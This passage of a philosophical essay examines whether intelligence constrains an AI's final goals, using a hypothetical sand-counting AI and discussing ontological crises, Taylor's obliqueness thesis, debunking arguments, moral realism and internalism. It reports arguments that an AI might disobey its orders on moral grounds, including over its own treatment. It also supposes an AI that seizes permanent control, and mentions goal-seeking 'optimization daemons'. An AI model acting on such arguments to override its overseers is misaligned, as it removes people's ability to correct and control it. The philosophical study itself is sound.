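New knowledge can also leave the sand-counter unable to apply its goal, even if it doesn't want to change it. Its programmer described the world as a list of objects, some of them grains. Modern physics describes the world as quantum fields, in which a grain is a long-lasting pattern with no exact edge. A utility function that takes a list of grains as its input is undefined for a list of field values.

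De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, called this kind of problem an ontological crisis. An agent may define its goal in terms of one ontology and then find a more accurate one in which the goal is not well defined. It has to resolve the crisis before it can plan toward its goal. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, gives an example in *Ontological Crisis in Humans*. A robot collects spare change around its owner's house until a prankster upgrades its world model to particle physics. Its utility function is written for coins with shapes and colors, so it returns an error when given particles, and the robot crashes.

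De Blanc's remedy is to translate the utility function. He considers models with a finite number of states and matches each state of the new model with a set of probabilities over states of the old one, trying to make the two models behave as similarly as possible. The utility of a new state is then the average utility of the old states it matches:

U₁(s) = Σ(r) φ(r|s) × U₀(r)

Here s is a state of the new model, r ranges over the states of the old one, U₀ is the old utility function, and φ(r|s) is the degree to which s corresponds to r.

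Suppose the sand-counter's old model allowed a speck on the beach to be either one grain, worth 1, or two grains, worth 2. Under the new physics, the sand-counter finds two quartz crystals joined by a thin bridge of mineral cement. If this pair behaves like two grains to degree 0.7 and like one grain to degree 0.3, it is worth 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.7 grains.

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* presents the method as ad hoc, limited to one class of ontologies, and too slow for large ones. Even a faster method would leave a choice, because the figure of 0.7 depends on which kinds of behavior we compare. In a sieve, the joined crystals behave like one grain, but in heavy surf they separate and behave like two. Even if the sand-counter knows the position of every atom in the bridge, it can't work out which comparison to use by measuring more. It can't work this out from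 its old goal either, since that goal didn't cover bridges. Bostrom's argument for keeping one's goals doesn't help, because both translations agree with the old goal in every case the old goal covered. The sand-counter needs some further rule, and a different rule would give it a slightly different goal.

For sand, the difference is small. If one speck in a thousand is a joined pair, two sand-counters with rival translations will disagree about the total by roughly a tenth of a percent, and both will still be counting sand. Other goals are affected much more. Miller and colleagues mention an AGI that wants to maximize the number of souls that go to heaven and then learns that heaven doesn't exist. One reply to Dai distinguishes things that turn out not to be *fundamental* from things that turn out not to be *real*. Grains are the first kind, because the word still refers to something in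 the new ontology, and heaven is the second.

An agent would never have a crisis if it could only consider hypotheses about arrangements of grains. It would explain strange observations by strange arrangements of grains, and its goal would keep applying. But such an agent wouldn't recognize the structure of a world made of fields. The sand-counter is described as recognizing that structure, so it cannot avoid the problem this way.

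Dai thinks people face the same problem. We divide the world into ourselves, other people and dumb matter, and our models treat pain almost as a label attached to a person, but physics has no such labels. In practice we keep the old ontology and use physics only for tasks such as predicting where a rocket will land, so we never have to decide which movements of particles amount to pain. Dai doubts that we could keep doing this if people had many copies of themselves or merged into group minds.

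The encyclopedia entry *Ontological Crisis* gives loss of faith in God as a clear human example. Dai considers it a mild crisis at most, since a world of people and matter is very similar with or without gods. He is more concerned that there may be no principled way to translate human values into physics, which might justify some existential despair. A commenter replied that the problem has too many solutions, since many translations would still have the robot collecting change in ordinary houses. The joined crystals suggest that the commenter is right about sand. But Dai's worry still applies to people who dislike moral arbitrariness, because many equally good translations give them no reason to prefer one.

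Another commenter proposed that the agent keep its old way of seeing and attach it to the new physics. The world produces the agent's everyday picture, and that picture produces a judgment of value, so the agent can run the two processes in sequence. The sand-counter would count whatever its original vision software would have classified as a grain. This gives a definite answer for the joined crystals, but the sand-counter would also count plastic beads if the software misclassified them as grains, and a sand-counter that understands quartz may not think it ever wanted to count beads.

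Gillis goes further in *The Orthogonality Thesis Ontological Crises*, arguing that a mind capable of pioneering science has to be open to changes in its values, so an AI rigid enough to stay with paperclips could not carry out the radical inquiry it would need for runaway growth. He is right that the sand-counter must give up its original description of a grain, but it doesn't follow that it must be open to wanting something unrelated to grains. Small changes in translation might add up over many scientific revolutions, but under every translation considered here, the sand-counter values the fields only where they form sand.

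### The obliqueness thesis

In 2024 the AI researcher Jessica Taylor used ontological change as one of several arguments against strong orthogonality in Yudkowsky's sense. She also rejects the opposite view, which she calls the *diagonality thesis*, that final goals converge to a single point as intelligence increases. Her own *obliqueness thesis* is that agents do not divide neatly into a belief part that converges and a goal part that stays free. Some parts of a mind change as it becomes more intelligent, without all minds ending up alike. She roughly guesses that values lie only about 3 degrees from the diagonal, while one reader guessed 60, but she admits it is unclear what she is measuring.

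Taylor argues that more intelligent agents tend to have more realistic ontologies, and that goals are easiest to state in the ontology an agent already uses. Paperclips are a natural goal for an agent of around human intelligence, but an awkward one for a mind that thinks in terms of fields. Dai replies that the lack so far of a satisfying method for translating between ontologies is only weak evidence that none exists. Taylor answers that a perfect translation would keep all the relations in the old theory and only add detail, whereas real changes in physics distort the old theory. We could measure the distortion, using the sieve or the surf for example, and choose the translation with the least. But choosing a measure seems to her more like having a preference than following a rule of rationality.

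A second argument is that values change with intelligence because more intelligent agents tend to be more coherent. Less intelligent agents tend to have muddled preferences that no utility function fits, while more intelligent ones come closer to the ideal of decision theory, partly because others can exploit inconsistent preferences for money. This is a fair objection to the idea that any set of preferences goes equally well with any level of intelligence, and Taylor thinks it casts some doubt even on the existence claim for very incoherent preferences. But coherence constrains the form of a goal much more than its content, so a perfectly coherent agent can still want sand. Another commenter argued that an arbitrarily intelligent agent should still be able to have any coherent utility function, provided it is stated in an ontology close enough to reality.

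Taylor also notes that many pairs of credences and utilities produce the same choices. If beliefs can be traded against values, and beliefs change with intelligence, values probably change too. She considers this one of her weaker arguments, because someone could reply that only certain beliefs change on reflection and that the goal trades against the beliefs that don't. She answers with logical induction, which models mathematical belief as a market. A logical inductor's credences in sentences that no proof can settle need not converge on one answer, but they still shift as the inductor makes them consistent with its other credences. If some of those sentences were about how good various outcomes are, its values would shift in the same way.

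One objection to Taylor's argument was that strong orthogonality already allows for such cases. If the best way to pursue a goal depends on an undecidable sentence, the difficulty comes from the goal itself. Another possible reply is that the sand-counter doesn't need a separate set of sentences about goodness to revise as it thinks, because its utility function is a count of grains. Taylor's argument applies to agents that work out what they value by reasoning about it, which probably includes people.

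An agent with separate parts for beliefs and goals may also fail to keep them separate. It may search through many possible programs for good predictions and find one that has its own goals and outcompetes the rest of the system. Taylor calls such programs *optimization daemons* and takes the danger as evidence that any workable division between beliefs and goals will look very different from the obvious one. The commenter who defended coherent goals was confident that designers could build something like an immune system against daemons. Argument alone won't resolve this engineering disagreement, since neither side has built such a system.

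Intelligent agents also notice symmetries and, in Taylor's view, tend to adjust their values to respect them. Someone who notices that a stranger's pain is just like her own may start to care about strangers. The sand-counter notices symmetries too, but it has no interest in similar grains on other beaches. An agent seems to need a prior wish to treat like cases alike, which humans often have, before it will respect the symmetries it sees.

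Taylor's last argument concerns human brains, where reflection and language plainly change what people act on. People can even switch between calling selfishness and altruism their final goal while behaving much the same. She acknowledges that this leaves open whether a superintelligence could have separate parts. The argument counts mainly against treating human values as a fixed point on Bostrom's graph.

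Together, her arguments make it likely that in many minds, including ours, learning and valuing change together. They weaken the case for strong orthogonality for goals stated in crude terms. But she grants that entities like paperclip maximizers seem possible, so her arguments leave the existence claim and the possibility of the sand-counter largely intact.

### Whether competition favors a love of intelligence

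*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay from April 2026, goes further toward convergence. It follows the philosopher Nick Land, who holds that agents come to want self-preservation, resources and, above all, the growth of intelligence for their own sake. The essay grants that a brilliant paperclip maximizer is possible and that intelligence does not imply human morality. But it claims that among agents that arise, improve themselves and compete in rich environments, those whose goals involve intelligence itself have a systematic advantage.

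The essay argues that a fixed goal burdens a paperclip maximizer, which has to keep translating between physics and the everyday notion of a paperclip, resist changes that would make its motives more adaptive, and defend itself against rivals without these burdens. The essay also suggests that goals broaden when intelligence grows, since our ancestors' urge to explore the next valley has led humans to map the cosmic microwave background.

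If this is right, sand-counters would tend to lose to agents that love understanding. But translation may take little effort, since the sand-counter has to decide only once how to treat joined crystals and can then use its physics like anyone else. It can also put off counting. A paperclip maximizer could spend nearly the whole life of the universe becoming more intelligent and make its paperclips at the end, and until then its behavior would give rivals little to exploit. The essay replies to such arguments that selection also tests whether motives survive reflection and unforeseen changes. That is true, but the essay gives no evidence that curiosity as a means to another goal fails this test more often than curiosity for its own sake.

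Critics also doubted that competition favors intelligence so consistently. One pointed to ants, which flourish because they are numerous and well adapted to their surroundings, and suggested that fast-changing agents that take few resources to make might defeat very clever ones. The essay's defender answered that ants aren't competing with us for the long-term future, and that we could change their environment faster than they could adapt. Another critic noted that thinking uses energy, so selection removes any intelligence whose benefits don't outweigh the energy it uses. Simple probes that copied themselves and consumed everything might then be the most natural winners. Taylor, who sympathizes with much of the essay, replied that intelligence brings in resources as well as using them, and that the winning groups would probably include some very intelligent members.

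According to the essay, the most serious difficulty for its argument is that an agent with a narrow goal could win once and then prevent all further competition. The essay's reply is that permanent control would require constant thought, since the winner would have to repair itself, police its descendants and anticipate new threats. This shows that the winner would need intelligence, but not that it would have to value intelligence as an end.

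The most common complaint was that the essay argues against something other than its title suggests. Strong orthogonality in Yudkowsky's sense concerns how hard it would be for someone with a deep understanding of intelligence to design an agent with a given goal. It could be true even if competition almost always produced agents of one kind. The complaint is fair. If maintaining a concept of paperclips takes resources, a human company that aliens paid by the paperclip would need the same resources, so the burden comes from the goal. The essay does challenge the expectation that minds arising from training and competition will keep whatever narrow goal they began with. It names findings that would count against its position, such as capable models that keep their exact training targets through major changes of ontology.

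### Learning where a goal came from

According to the same essay, the usual story of a conquering paperclip maximizer works only if the agent is "oblivious enough to never notice its terminal target is a training artifact." The sand-counter has noticed this about its own target, since it knows how arbitrarily its programmer chose the island. Philosophers use the term *debunking argument* for an argument that discredits an attitude by citing its origin, and such arguments clearly work against some beliefs.

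Suppose the sand-counter finds that the same programmer, with no evidence, also typed in a credence of 0.9 that the number of grains on Boracay is odd. It should go back to 0.5, because a credence is supposed to match the facts and the process that produced the 0.9 had no connection with the number of grains. The programmer chose the goal just as arbitrarily, but a desire is not supposed to match the facts, so the sand-counter does not have the same reason to revise its goal.

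Sharon Street's *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) makes the best-known debunking argument about values. Natural selection has strongly influenced what people value. Street asks realists, who believe that some things are valuable independently of anyone's attitudes, how this influence relates to the truth about those values. If there is no relation, it would be a remarkable coincidence if our values were correct. If realists answer that selection favored ancestors who perceived the true values, they are making a scientific claim. Street thinks this claim explains less than the simpler hypothesis that certain attitudes, such as caring for one's children, helped our ancestors reproduce, whether or not what they valued was objectively good.

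Street argues against the belief that an independent truth determines whether our values are correct, but she doesn't conclude that we should stop caring for our children. On her view, what is valuable depends on what valuing creatures care about, so we can keep an attitude after discovering that evolution produced it. That discovery is harder to accommodate for someone who still believes in an independent truth. Michael Dale and Bradford Saad apply the problem to AI in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (2024). If debunking arguments discredit some human values, people who want to align an AI with human values have to ask which of those values it should share.

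Whether the discovery matters depends on why the sand-counter counts. One version simply wants the grains counted. Another wants to do whatever is most worth doing, and counts sand because it found a file that recommended counting and assumed the author had good grounds. The two may behave identically for years. When both learn about the programmer's afternoon, the second loses its only reason for thinking that counting is worthwhile and starts looking for something better to do. The first never relied on the programmer's judgment, so learning that the judgment was careless gives it no reason to stop.

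An agent might, however, have a separate aversion to acting on arbitrary goals, as Dai remarks many people do. A sand-counter with that aversion might well give up counting after reading its file, but only because the aversion was already there and outweighed its desire to count. Without such an aversion, an arbitrary origin undermines a goal only if the agent holds that goal because it believes the goal is correct.

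People often can't tell which kind of agent they are. One person who replied to Dai had become depressed after concluding that the universe had no meaning, and saw no point in existing. After about two weeks, this person decided that they cared because their genes and brain had made them that way, found that this was enough, and reported loving life more than before. A single recollection proves little, but it fits the distinction, because most of this person's caring turned out not to depend on believing that the universe supplied a purpose.

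Thomas Nagel's essay *The Absurd* (1971) explains why the discovery troubles people even when it refutes nothing. Nagel suggests that something is absurd when pretension and reality clash, as when someone's trousers fall down while he is being knighted. Human life is absurd because we can't help taking our concerns seriously but can always step back and see them as arbitrary, with the detached amazement of someone watching an ant struggle up a heap of sand. A mouse can't step back, so its life isn't absurd. Nagel adds that a larger purpose wouldn't help, because we could step back from that too. He doesn't think stepping back gives us a reason to stop taking our concerns seriously, because if nothing matters from that distant point of view, then neither does the fact that nothing matters.

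The sand-counter can consider its counting from the point of view of a distant galaxy as well as anyone can, and agree that nothing there depends on the result. It takes counting seriously in the sense that it devotes all its resources to it. But it never claimed that the count deserved them, so this view doesn't contradict anything it believes.

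## Whether knowing objective values would motivate an intelligence

The sand-counter could believe every fact on its list about its own foundations and go on counting, because nothing on the list was about what is good. Some philosophers would say the list left out the most fundamental fact. They think value is part of the world's basic structure, or that no mind can fully understand the world without coming to love it.

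### Value in the structure of the world

In the *Republic*, Plato's Socrates compares the Form of the Good to the sun. (Forms are the perfect, unchanging originals that ordinary things imperfectly resemble.) Just as the sun lets us see things and makes them grow, the Good makes the other Forms knowable and gives them their being. On this view, someone who had learned all of mathematics but not the Good would not fully understand even the mathematics. Plato also thought that people who see the Good want to keep looking at it, so his ideal city must compel its philosophers to return and govern. In the *Protagoras*, his Socrates argues that nobody knowingly does wrong. People who seem to do so have misjudged which option is better, much as we misjudge the size of distant things.

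Baruch Spinoza's *Ethics* (1677) is a less straightforward case because Spinoza did not think nature is good. He held that there is only one substance, which he called God or Nature, that everything follows from it by necessity, and that we call things good or bad according to how they affect us. But he argued that understanding this produces love. In his account, everything strives to keep existing, joy is what a mind feels when its power increases, and love is joy together with the idea of its cause. When a mind understands how something follows from God's nature, its power of thinking increases, so it feels joy, and it thinks of God as the cause. He called this the intellectual love of God, and added that someone who has it won't try to make God love them back.

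If Spinoza was right, recognition itself produces valuing, whether or not there are any objective values. His argument depends on the doubtful claim that an increase in power brings joy. Learning physics does make the sand-counter more powerful, but it is hard to see why becoming more powerful has to please every machine.

In *Value and Existence* (1979), the philosopher John Leslie argues that the world exists because a good world ought to exist, and that this requirement is enough to create it without anyone to carry it out. The amount of suffering in the world is an obvious difficulty for this view. But if Leslie is right, the laws of physics depend on a fact about goodness, which would make that fact part of ultimate structure. Even so, the requirement might have no influence on the minds inside the world it creates. The sand-counter could keep counting sand even after accepting Leslie's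 explanation and using it to predict what kind of laws to expect.

If Plato or Leslie is right, a full account of structure includes facts about value. We would still need another argument to show that an agent who knew those facts would care about them.

### The argument from objective values

*Moral realism* is the view that there are objective moral facts, which do not depend on what anyone thinks. A realist need not believe that goodness created the world. Häggström considered realism as a possible weakness in Bostrom's theory of AI goals in *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2019). Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

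1. There are objective facts about what is worth pursuing.
2. A sufficiently intelligent agent would know them.
3. Knowing them would give the agent some motivation to pursue those things.
4. That motivation would win over the agent's other goals.

If all four are true, a sufficiently intelligent sand-counter would stop counting and do something better, unless counting sand were the best thing to do.

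In a recent version, *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that if realism is true and a future AI is a genuine moral agent, the AI will align with the objective values whether or not its designers want it to. The paper adds that if the AI finds that its orders conflict with those values, it will be morally obliged to disobey, and that one likely conflict is over how people treat the AI itself. But people often fail to do what they are obliged to do, so the obligation alone doesn't show that the AI would disobey.

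Even a sound argument of this kind might not answer question 1, which is whether an intelligence could recognize the ultimate structure of its world and place no final value on it. Suppose pleasure is the only thing objectively worth pursuing. An agent moved by this fact would pursue pleasure, but the laws of physics could still matter to it only as a means. To rule out indifference to structure, the argument needs the further premise that knowing or contemplating structure is itself worth pursuing, as Plato thought. Without that premise, it could show that paperclip maximizers are impossible but leave open whether a highly intelligent agent could value physics only for its usefulness.

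### Mackie's doubts about objective values

The philosopher J. L. Mackie argued against objective values in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977). His *argument from queerness* is that such values would be unlike anything else in the universe. He used Plato's Form of the Good to illustrate what they would have to be like, since knowing it is supposed to tell a person what to do and give them an overriding motive to do it. To detect objective values, we would need a faculty different from our ordinary ways of knowing things. Anyone who believes in them would also have to explain how an act's natural features, such as causing pain for fun, are connected to the further fact that it is wrong.

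Mackie concluded that moral judgments are false because they presuppose an objective authority that nothing has, a view called *error theory*. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) explains that one can reject error theory without being a realist, because some moral statements might be true without presupposing objective moral facts. The argument from objective values would then lack its starting premise, even though "cruelty is wrong" would be true.

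Realists often reply that other accepted facts are strange too. In *the orthogonality thesis is not obviously true*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog points out that an AI capable of taking over the world would surely know calculus, and would know that there can't be married bachelors. These facts aren't about physical objects, and if the AI can discover them, it should be able to discover moral facts as well. This is a good answer to the objection about a special faculty but a weaker one to the objection about motives, because learning that 7 is prime doesn't give anyone a reason to do anything. Mathematics therefore provides no example of a fact that motivates whoever knows it.

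A realist can give up the claim that moral facts motivate anyone who knows them, and say that these facts are objective but motivate only people who care about morality. Realism is then much easier to believe, and the sand-counter could learn every moral fact without changing. Mackie's objection is therefore strongest against the kind of realism on which learning moral facts would change the sand-counter.

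Moral disagreement is another argument against realism. If there are moral facts and people can discover them by inquiry, opinions should gradually converge, but on many questions they haven't. Not every disagreement counts, since two people may disagree about a policy only because they expect different results from it. Hassan, in *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*, defines a *fundamental* disagreement as one that would persist even if everyone involved were rational, willing to respond to new evidence and fully informed of the relevant non-moral facts. Nobody has observed people in that condition, so it's hard to say how many of our disagreements are fundamental. Two superintelligences that agreed about all of physics and still disagreed about what was worth doing would be better evidence against realism. But a realist could reply that one of them had failed to find the truth.

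### Whether intelligence would discover them

That reply separates intelligence from moral insight. Bostrom allowed for this gap when he suggested that an agent might plan impeccably but lack the faculty needed to grasp moral facts. One response to Bentham's Bulldog explains how the gap could arise even if grasping moral facts takes no special faculty. It compares all possible beliefs to a giant spider's web with many centers, each a set of beliefs that fit together perfectly. Reasoning moves a thinker along the threads toward greater coherence. But nothing marks the true center, so a thinker who starts in the wrong place will reach a coherent set of false beliefs and have no reason to leave it.

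Bentham's Bulldog answers that reasoning makes our beliefs coherent and also lets us grasp new truths. On this view, someone who had never seen anything wrong with ignoring pain on future Tuesdays could come to see the problem by thinking about it.

This happens in mathematics, but the sand-counter can check most of its beliefs against observation as well as for coherence. If it adopts an elegant but false theory of the tides, water will reach the flats at an hour the theory didn't predict. A false theory of value would produce no such surprise, at least none that anyone has described. An agent could therefore be extremely good at prediction without any practice in correcting mistakes about what is worth pursuing.

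Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *Convergence and Compromise*, raise a similar doubt about people with superintelligent advisers. They expect AI to reason about ethics better than any human and to clear up many disagreements that rest on factual errors, but they still think it unlikely that most people with power would come to share accurate moral views and act on them. People now agree on the value of health and wealth partly because both are useful for almost any purpose. Few people have done much moral reflection, and more of it could drive them apart, just as two people who start walking from the same spot are still close after 10 meters but may be very far apart after 100 miles. Moorhouse and MacAskill are writing about the future of society, but the same worry applies to AIs with different starting points.

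Some philosophers have tried to derive morality from agency itself, which would make starting points irrelevant. Alan Gewirth's *Principle of Generic Consistency* is the best-known attempt, and Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, mention a 2008 suggestion that AI systems would converge on certain moral systems because of it. Roughly, Gewirth argued as follows:

- Anyone who acts for a purpose needs freedom and well-being in order to act.
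- So every agent must claim a right to them.
- An agent's only ground for this claim is that it acts for purposes.
- So to be consistent, it must grant the same right to everyone else who does.

The sand-counter could stop at the second step. It needs electricity and will protect its cables, but it doesn't have to claim that anyone who cuts them has wronged it. It can expect the villagers to protect their own supply in the same way, without inconsistency.

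### Internalism and the amoralist

Suppose the sand-counter does discover that it ought to leave the island's turtle nests alone. Would this give it any motivation to do so?

Motivational internalists hold that knowing objective values would motivate an intelligence. On the strong version, anyone who sincerely judges that she morally ought to do something necessarily has at least some motivation to do it. Externalists deny that the connection is necessary. They can agree that most people who think stealing is wrong would rather not steal, but they explain this by something in addition to the judgment, such as a desire to be good.

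Many internalists hold only a *conditional* version, on which the judgment motivates a person if she is, for example, psychologically normal or practically rational. That version doesn't help show that a sand-counter is impossible. A sand-counter isn't psychologically normal by any human standard, and part of the dispute is whether practical rationality requires more than skill at achieving one's goals. So the argument from objective values needs the strong version.

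The standard objection to strong internalism is the *amoralist*, a person who understands morality very well and doesn't care about it. He can tell you what you ought to do and might write excellent papers on ethics, but his conclusions never motivate him. Some psychopaths may be like this.

Strong internalists can accept that such people exist, but they deny that the amoralist makes genuine moral judgments. The philosopher R. M. Hare thought that such a person may use moral words as if in inverted commas, so that by "stealing is wrong" the amoralist means only that people call stealing "wrong". Others say that the amoralist doesn't fully grasp moral concepts, much as someone blind from birth might not fully grasp the concept of red. Externalists find this unconvincing, because the amoralist gives the right answers for the right reasons and seems to lack only the motivation.

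### Dung's reply

Dung makes two points in defense of the orthogonality thesis. The first is that moral understanding is distinct from moral motivation. The thesis allows that a superintelligence might be better than anyone at answering "What ought I to do?" and implies only that it might not care about the answer. If its only final goal is to make paperclips, it will usually have no reason to adopt the goal it believes is morally right, because Bostrom's argument for keeping one's goals applies.

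The obvious objection is that people change their final goals on reflection. Dung offers two answers. Our real final goals may be basic drives, like those for food and oxygen, which we don't revise. Or humans may differ from AI systems, whose training may fix their goals by a process independent of their reasoning. The first answer seems wrong if a final goal is anything an agent pursues for its own sake, because people pursue friendship and music that way and sometimes come to care about them more or less after thinking about their lives. The second answer is better, but it makes orthogonality depend on how a particular mind works.

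Dung's first point also assumes that only an agent's existing goals can motivate it. This assumption is close to Hume's view, and strong internalists who think moral judgments are beliefs reject it. So he turns to the argument that if realism and internalism are both true and moral facts are knowable, a superintelligence would have to be moral.

He notes that these views are fairly popular. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, the largest survey of professional philosophers, metaethicists (philosophers who study the nature of morality) answered as follows:

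| Question | Accept or lean toward | Reject or lean against | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral realism | 65.35% | 25.88% | 11.40% |
| Moral internalism | 41.18% | 44.80% | 16.74% |

If the same people answered both questions, the figures show only that between 7 and 41 percent lean toward both realism and externalism. Multiplying 65 percent by 41 percent gives about 27 percent, but this assumes that opinions on the two questions are independent, and Dung points out that realists are more likely than others to be externalists. This is understandable, since a fact that holds whatever anyone thinks seems like something a person could know without caring about it. The survey did not ask whether moral facts are knowable, though Dung says that few philosophers now deny it for reasons of general moral skepticism.

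Dung's second point is that the argument would fail even if we granted its premises about realism and internalism. Internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgment, not a prediction about what will happen inside a machine. Every bachelor is necessarily unmarried, but a bachelor can still marry; he just stops being a bachelor. Similarly, strong internalism doesn't rule out a superintelligence that says "killing is wrong" and then turns all humans into paperclips without hesitation. It implies only that the superintelligence wasn't making a sincere moral judgment, which Dung describes as "not comforting."

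I think this is correct as a matter of logic, and it shows where the four premises come apart.

Strong internalists can still hold that moral knowledge motivates, but they can no longer assume that a sufficiently intelligent agent would have moral knowledge. On their view, such knowledge requires motivation, which skill at prediction and planning doesn't guarantee.

If facts about value belong to ultimate structure, and an agent can know them only by making judgments that motivate it, then the sand-counter, which is unmoved by value, would not know everything about its world. That would be a serious result, so it matters what the sand-counter would be missing.

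Suppose the sand-counter can tell which acts are wrong, even in cases no human has considered, and uses this to predict which customs the villagers will give up once they think them through. Hare's inverted commas don't fit well here, because people don't yet call these acts anything. An internalist could say that the sand-counter is only predicting what people would think. But realists hold that people could be wrong even after careful thought. If the sand-counter gave the right answer in those cases too, the best explanation would be that it was representing the moral facts themselves. It would then have an accurate representation that it used in inference, which is all that recognition means here. The internalist may refuse to call this moral judgment, but it seems to lack only the motivation.

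### How strong the motivation would have to be

Internalism implies only some motivation, which may be very weak. Suppose the sand-counter comes to care about turtle nests and would give up 10 grains to save a nest. If driving around a nest means losing 1,000 grains, its machines will drive over the nest, and the turtles will be no safer than if it were indifferent to them.

Philosophers call knowingly acting against one's better judgment *akrasia*, or weakness of will. Plato's Socrates denied that this happens, and Bentham's Bulldog thinks a fully rational AI would be free of it. But the sand-counter compares two things it cares about and acts on the stronger concern, so its will isn't weak. Calling this a failure of reason assumes that moral considerations should outweigh all others. That may be true, but an agent could fail to give them that weight and still forecast the tides perfectly.

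The motivation would be stronger if the agent already wanted to do whatever is best, like the version of the sand-counter that looked for something better to do once it learned how its goal was chosen. Moorhouse and MacAskill call this wanting to promote the good *de dicto*. Wanting to promote the good *de re* means wanting some particular thing that one believes is best, such as helping the poor. Every discovery about value matters to an agent that wants the good *de dicto*, because it already wants to do whatever turns out to be best.

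The biologist Patrik Lindenfors once asked Häggström why a supremely intelligent paperclip maximizer couldn't see that preserving ecosystems was a better goal and switch to it. Häggström answered that if it did, its goal had always been to make paperclips until it found something worthier, rather than simply to maximize them. He explained how to describe an AI that switches, but not whether every sufficiently intelligent AI would switch, which is what Lindenfors wanted to know.

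### Shared roots of moral and general learning

The philosopher Peter Railton offers a reason, independent of internalism, to expect intelligence and morality to develop together. In *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* (2020), he argues that humans develop moral sensitivity along with their general ability to learn. He suggests that in a highly intelligent machine, too, this sensitivity might be hard to remove without serious damage to the rest of its intelligence. If designers instead added moral principles to a finished intelligence, they could presumably remove them without making it less intelligent.

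Other people are the most important part of an infant's world, so an infant has to learn to predict them. This requires seeing things from points of view other than its own, much as foraging animals make mental maps that aren't centered on themselves. Infants can recognize other people's goals by about nine months. In their second year, toddlers will help a stranger finish a task without being offered a reward. At three or four, children in a range of cultures resist rules from adults in authority that they consider unduly harmful or unfair. Children who are better at understanding other minds tend to get along better with their peers.

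Railton finds signs of the same general skills in adults when he informally polls his students about runaway trolleys. About 80 percent say you should pull a switch that diverts a trolley from five workers onto one, but about 75 percent say you should not push a large man off a footbridge to stop it. To test the popular explanation that people recoil from using physical force, Railton asks about a case where you could save the five by beckoning to a man across the track, who would step in front of the trolley. Between 60 and 70 percent say you shouldn't, even though you would never touch him.

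Most of the students would also trust a roommate less after learning that the roommate had pushed or beckoned, but not after learning that they had pulled the switch. Railton infers that the students judge the act partly by imagining what kind of person would do it, which draws on everything they know about people. He acknowledges that these polls are only suggestive.

His other evidence comes from psychopathy. Psychopaths tend to have serious problems with attention, impulse control and foreseeing bad outcomes, even for themselves. Some manipulative people are quite intelligent and do well by exploiting others. But Railton thinks exploiting a community is different from building one, and that human intelligence depends on communities in which people share what they know. For example, if self-driving cars pooled their driving data, they would learn to drive safely much faster than if each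 used its own data to gain an advantage.

This is a strong case that in humans, learning about the world and learning about right and wrong use many of the same abilities. It is less clear that both kinds of learning require the same motives. Railton says that in place of human empathy, an artificial system would need to model other people's goals accurately and give those goals weight for their own sake. A swindler is good at modeling people's goals without giving them that weight. The sand-counter could share its tide data with other machines because it gets useful data in return, and stop when it no longer does.

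Railton could answer that a society of such machines would learn less than one whose members cooperate by default, and this may well be true. But this claim is about which minds would flourish, and as Dung observes, Railton doesn't argue that a superintelligence can't be built any other way.

Railton's account of curiosity is more relevant to ultimate structure. He thinks infants need to be disturbed by failed expectations even when nothing they want is at stake, because otherwise they wouldn't look for the reason. They also have to trust their senses and other people before they have any evidence that either is reliable. If every mind that learns from scratch must begin this way, a sand-counter that taught itself physics would have started out caring about structure for its own sake. It could have lost that concern later, and a sand-counter that received its knowledge from its makers might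 never have had it.

### What a far greater mind might see

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has cited history as evidence that intelligence improves people's values. As Dung reports it, his argument is that very few of the great scientists and intellectuals of the twentieth century supported the Nazis, with the physicist Werner Heisenberg perhaps the most striking exception. Most of the outstanding researchers left Germany and Austria and spoke out against Hitler, unlike much of the population. However, many of those who left were Jewish, and the regime had driven them from their posts, so they did not need exceptional intelligence to see what was wrong with it.

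Bentham's Bulldog's main argument resembles Müller and Cannon's in treating instrumental rationality as only one part of rationality. On this view, expecting a vast intelligence to reason well about means but not ends is like expecting it to reason well about everything except black holes. Evolution shaped us to reproduce, but the general reasoning ability it gave us also lets us see that it is irrational not to care what happens to us on future Tuesdays. A mind far beyond ours should likewise see that some aims aren't worth having. Bentham's Bulldog is not certain of this, and gives realism a probability of about 85 percent and the orthogonality thesis about 50 percent.

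The comparison with black holes is a fair challenge to anyone who thinks a superintelligence couldn't *think* about ends. It is less of a challenge to someone who thinks the sand-counter could reach the right conclusions about ends and not act on them. Parfit's example of the man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays has a similar limit. Most of us already care about our pain on every day of the week, so we don't acquire a new desire when we condemn him. Parfit also describes the man as having no facts left to discover.

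Bentham's Bulldog has a better argument, based on experience. Perhaps an agent that has never felt pleasure doesn't know what it is missing, and once it felt pleasure would realize that pleasure is more worth producing than paperclips. An AI that wasn't conscious might even try to become conscious, just as we might try an unfamiliar experience if many alien civilizations assured us it was the best thing there is.

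A sand-counter that felt pleasure might well start to want more of it, but this would not show that knowledge had changed its goal. The machine would also have gained the capacity for pleasure, and on some theories of desire, gaining that capacity already means gaining a desire. The sand-counter would also need a reason to try the experiment. If it already wanted to find out what was best, the aliens' advice would interest it. Otherwise it would probably expect to count less sand afterward, and decline.

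Even so, many people find it hard to believe that a very intelligent mind could keep a trivial goal. Myers and Everett studied this expectation in nine preregistered studies with about 3,900 participants, most of them British. In one study, 362 people read about either a man named Tom or an AI called OmegaAI, who began with low intelligence and became extremely intelligent through a sudden breakthrough. The instructions defined intelligence only as the ability to achieve whatever goal one has. Participants reasonably expected Tom or the AI to understand morality better after the breakthrough, but they also expected him or it to care more about avoiding harm, helping others and being fair. Ratings of this moral motivation rose by 1.07 standard deviations for the AI and by 0.56 for Tom.

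In a further study, 365 people said directly how much they thought the breakthrough would change each trait. They expected moral motivation to increase in both the AI and the human, though less than moral understanding. They expected both to become more trustworthy but also more dangerous.

These studies measured what people expect of imaginary agents, and Myers and Everett point out that the orthogonality thesis could be true or false whatever the public believes. But the results give us a reason to be careful with our own intuitions, because people attributed kinder motives to an agent after learning only that it had become better at getting what it wanted. Someone who finds the sand-counter implausible may be making the same inference.

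## What language models show about knowledge and values

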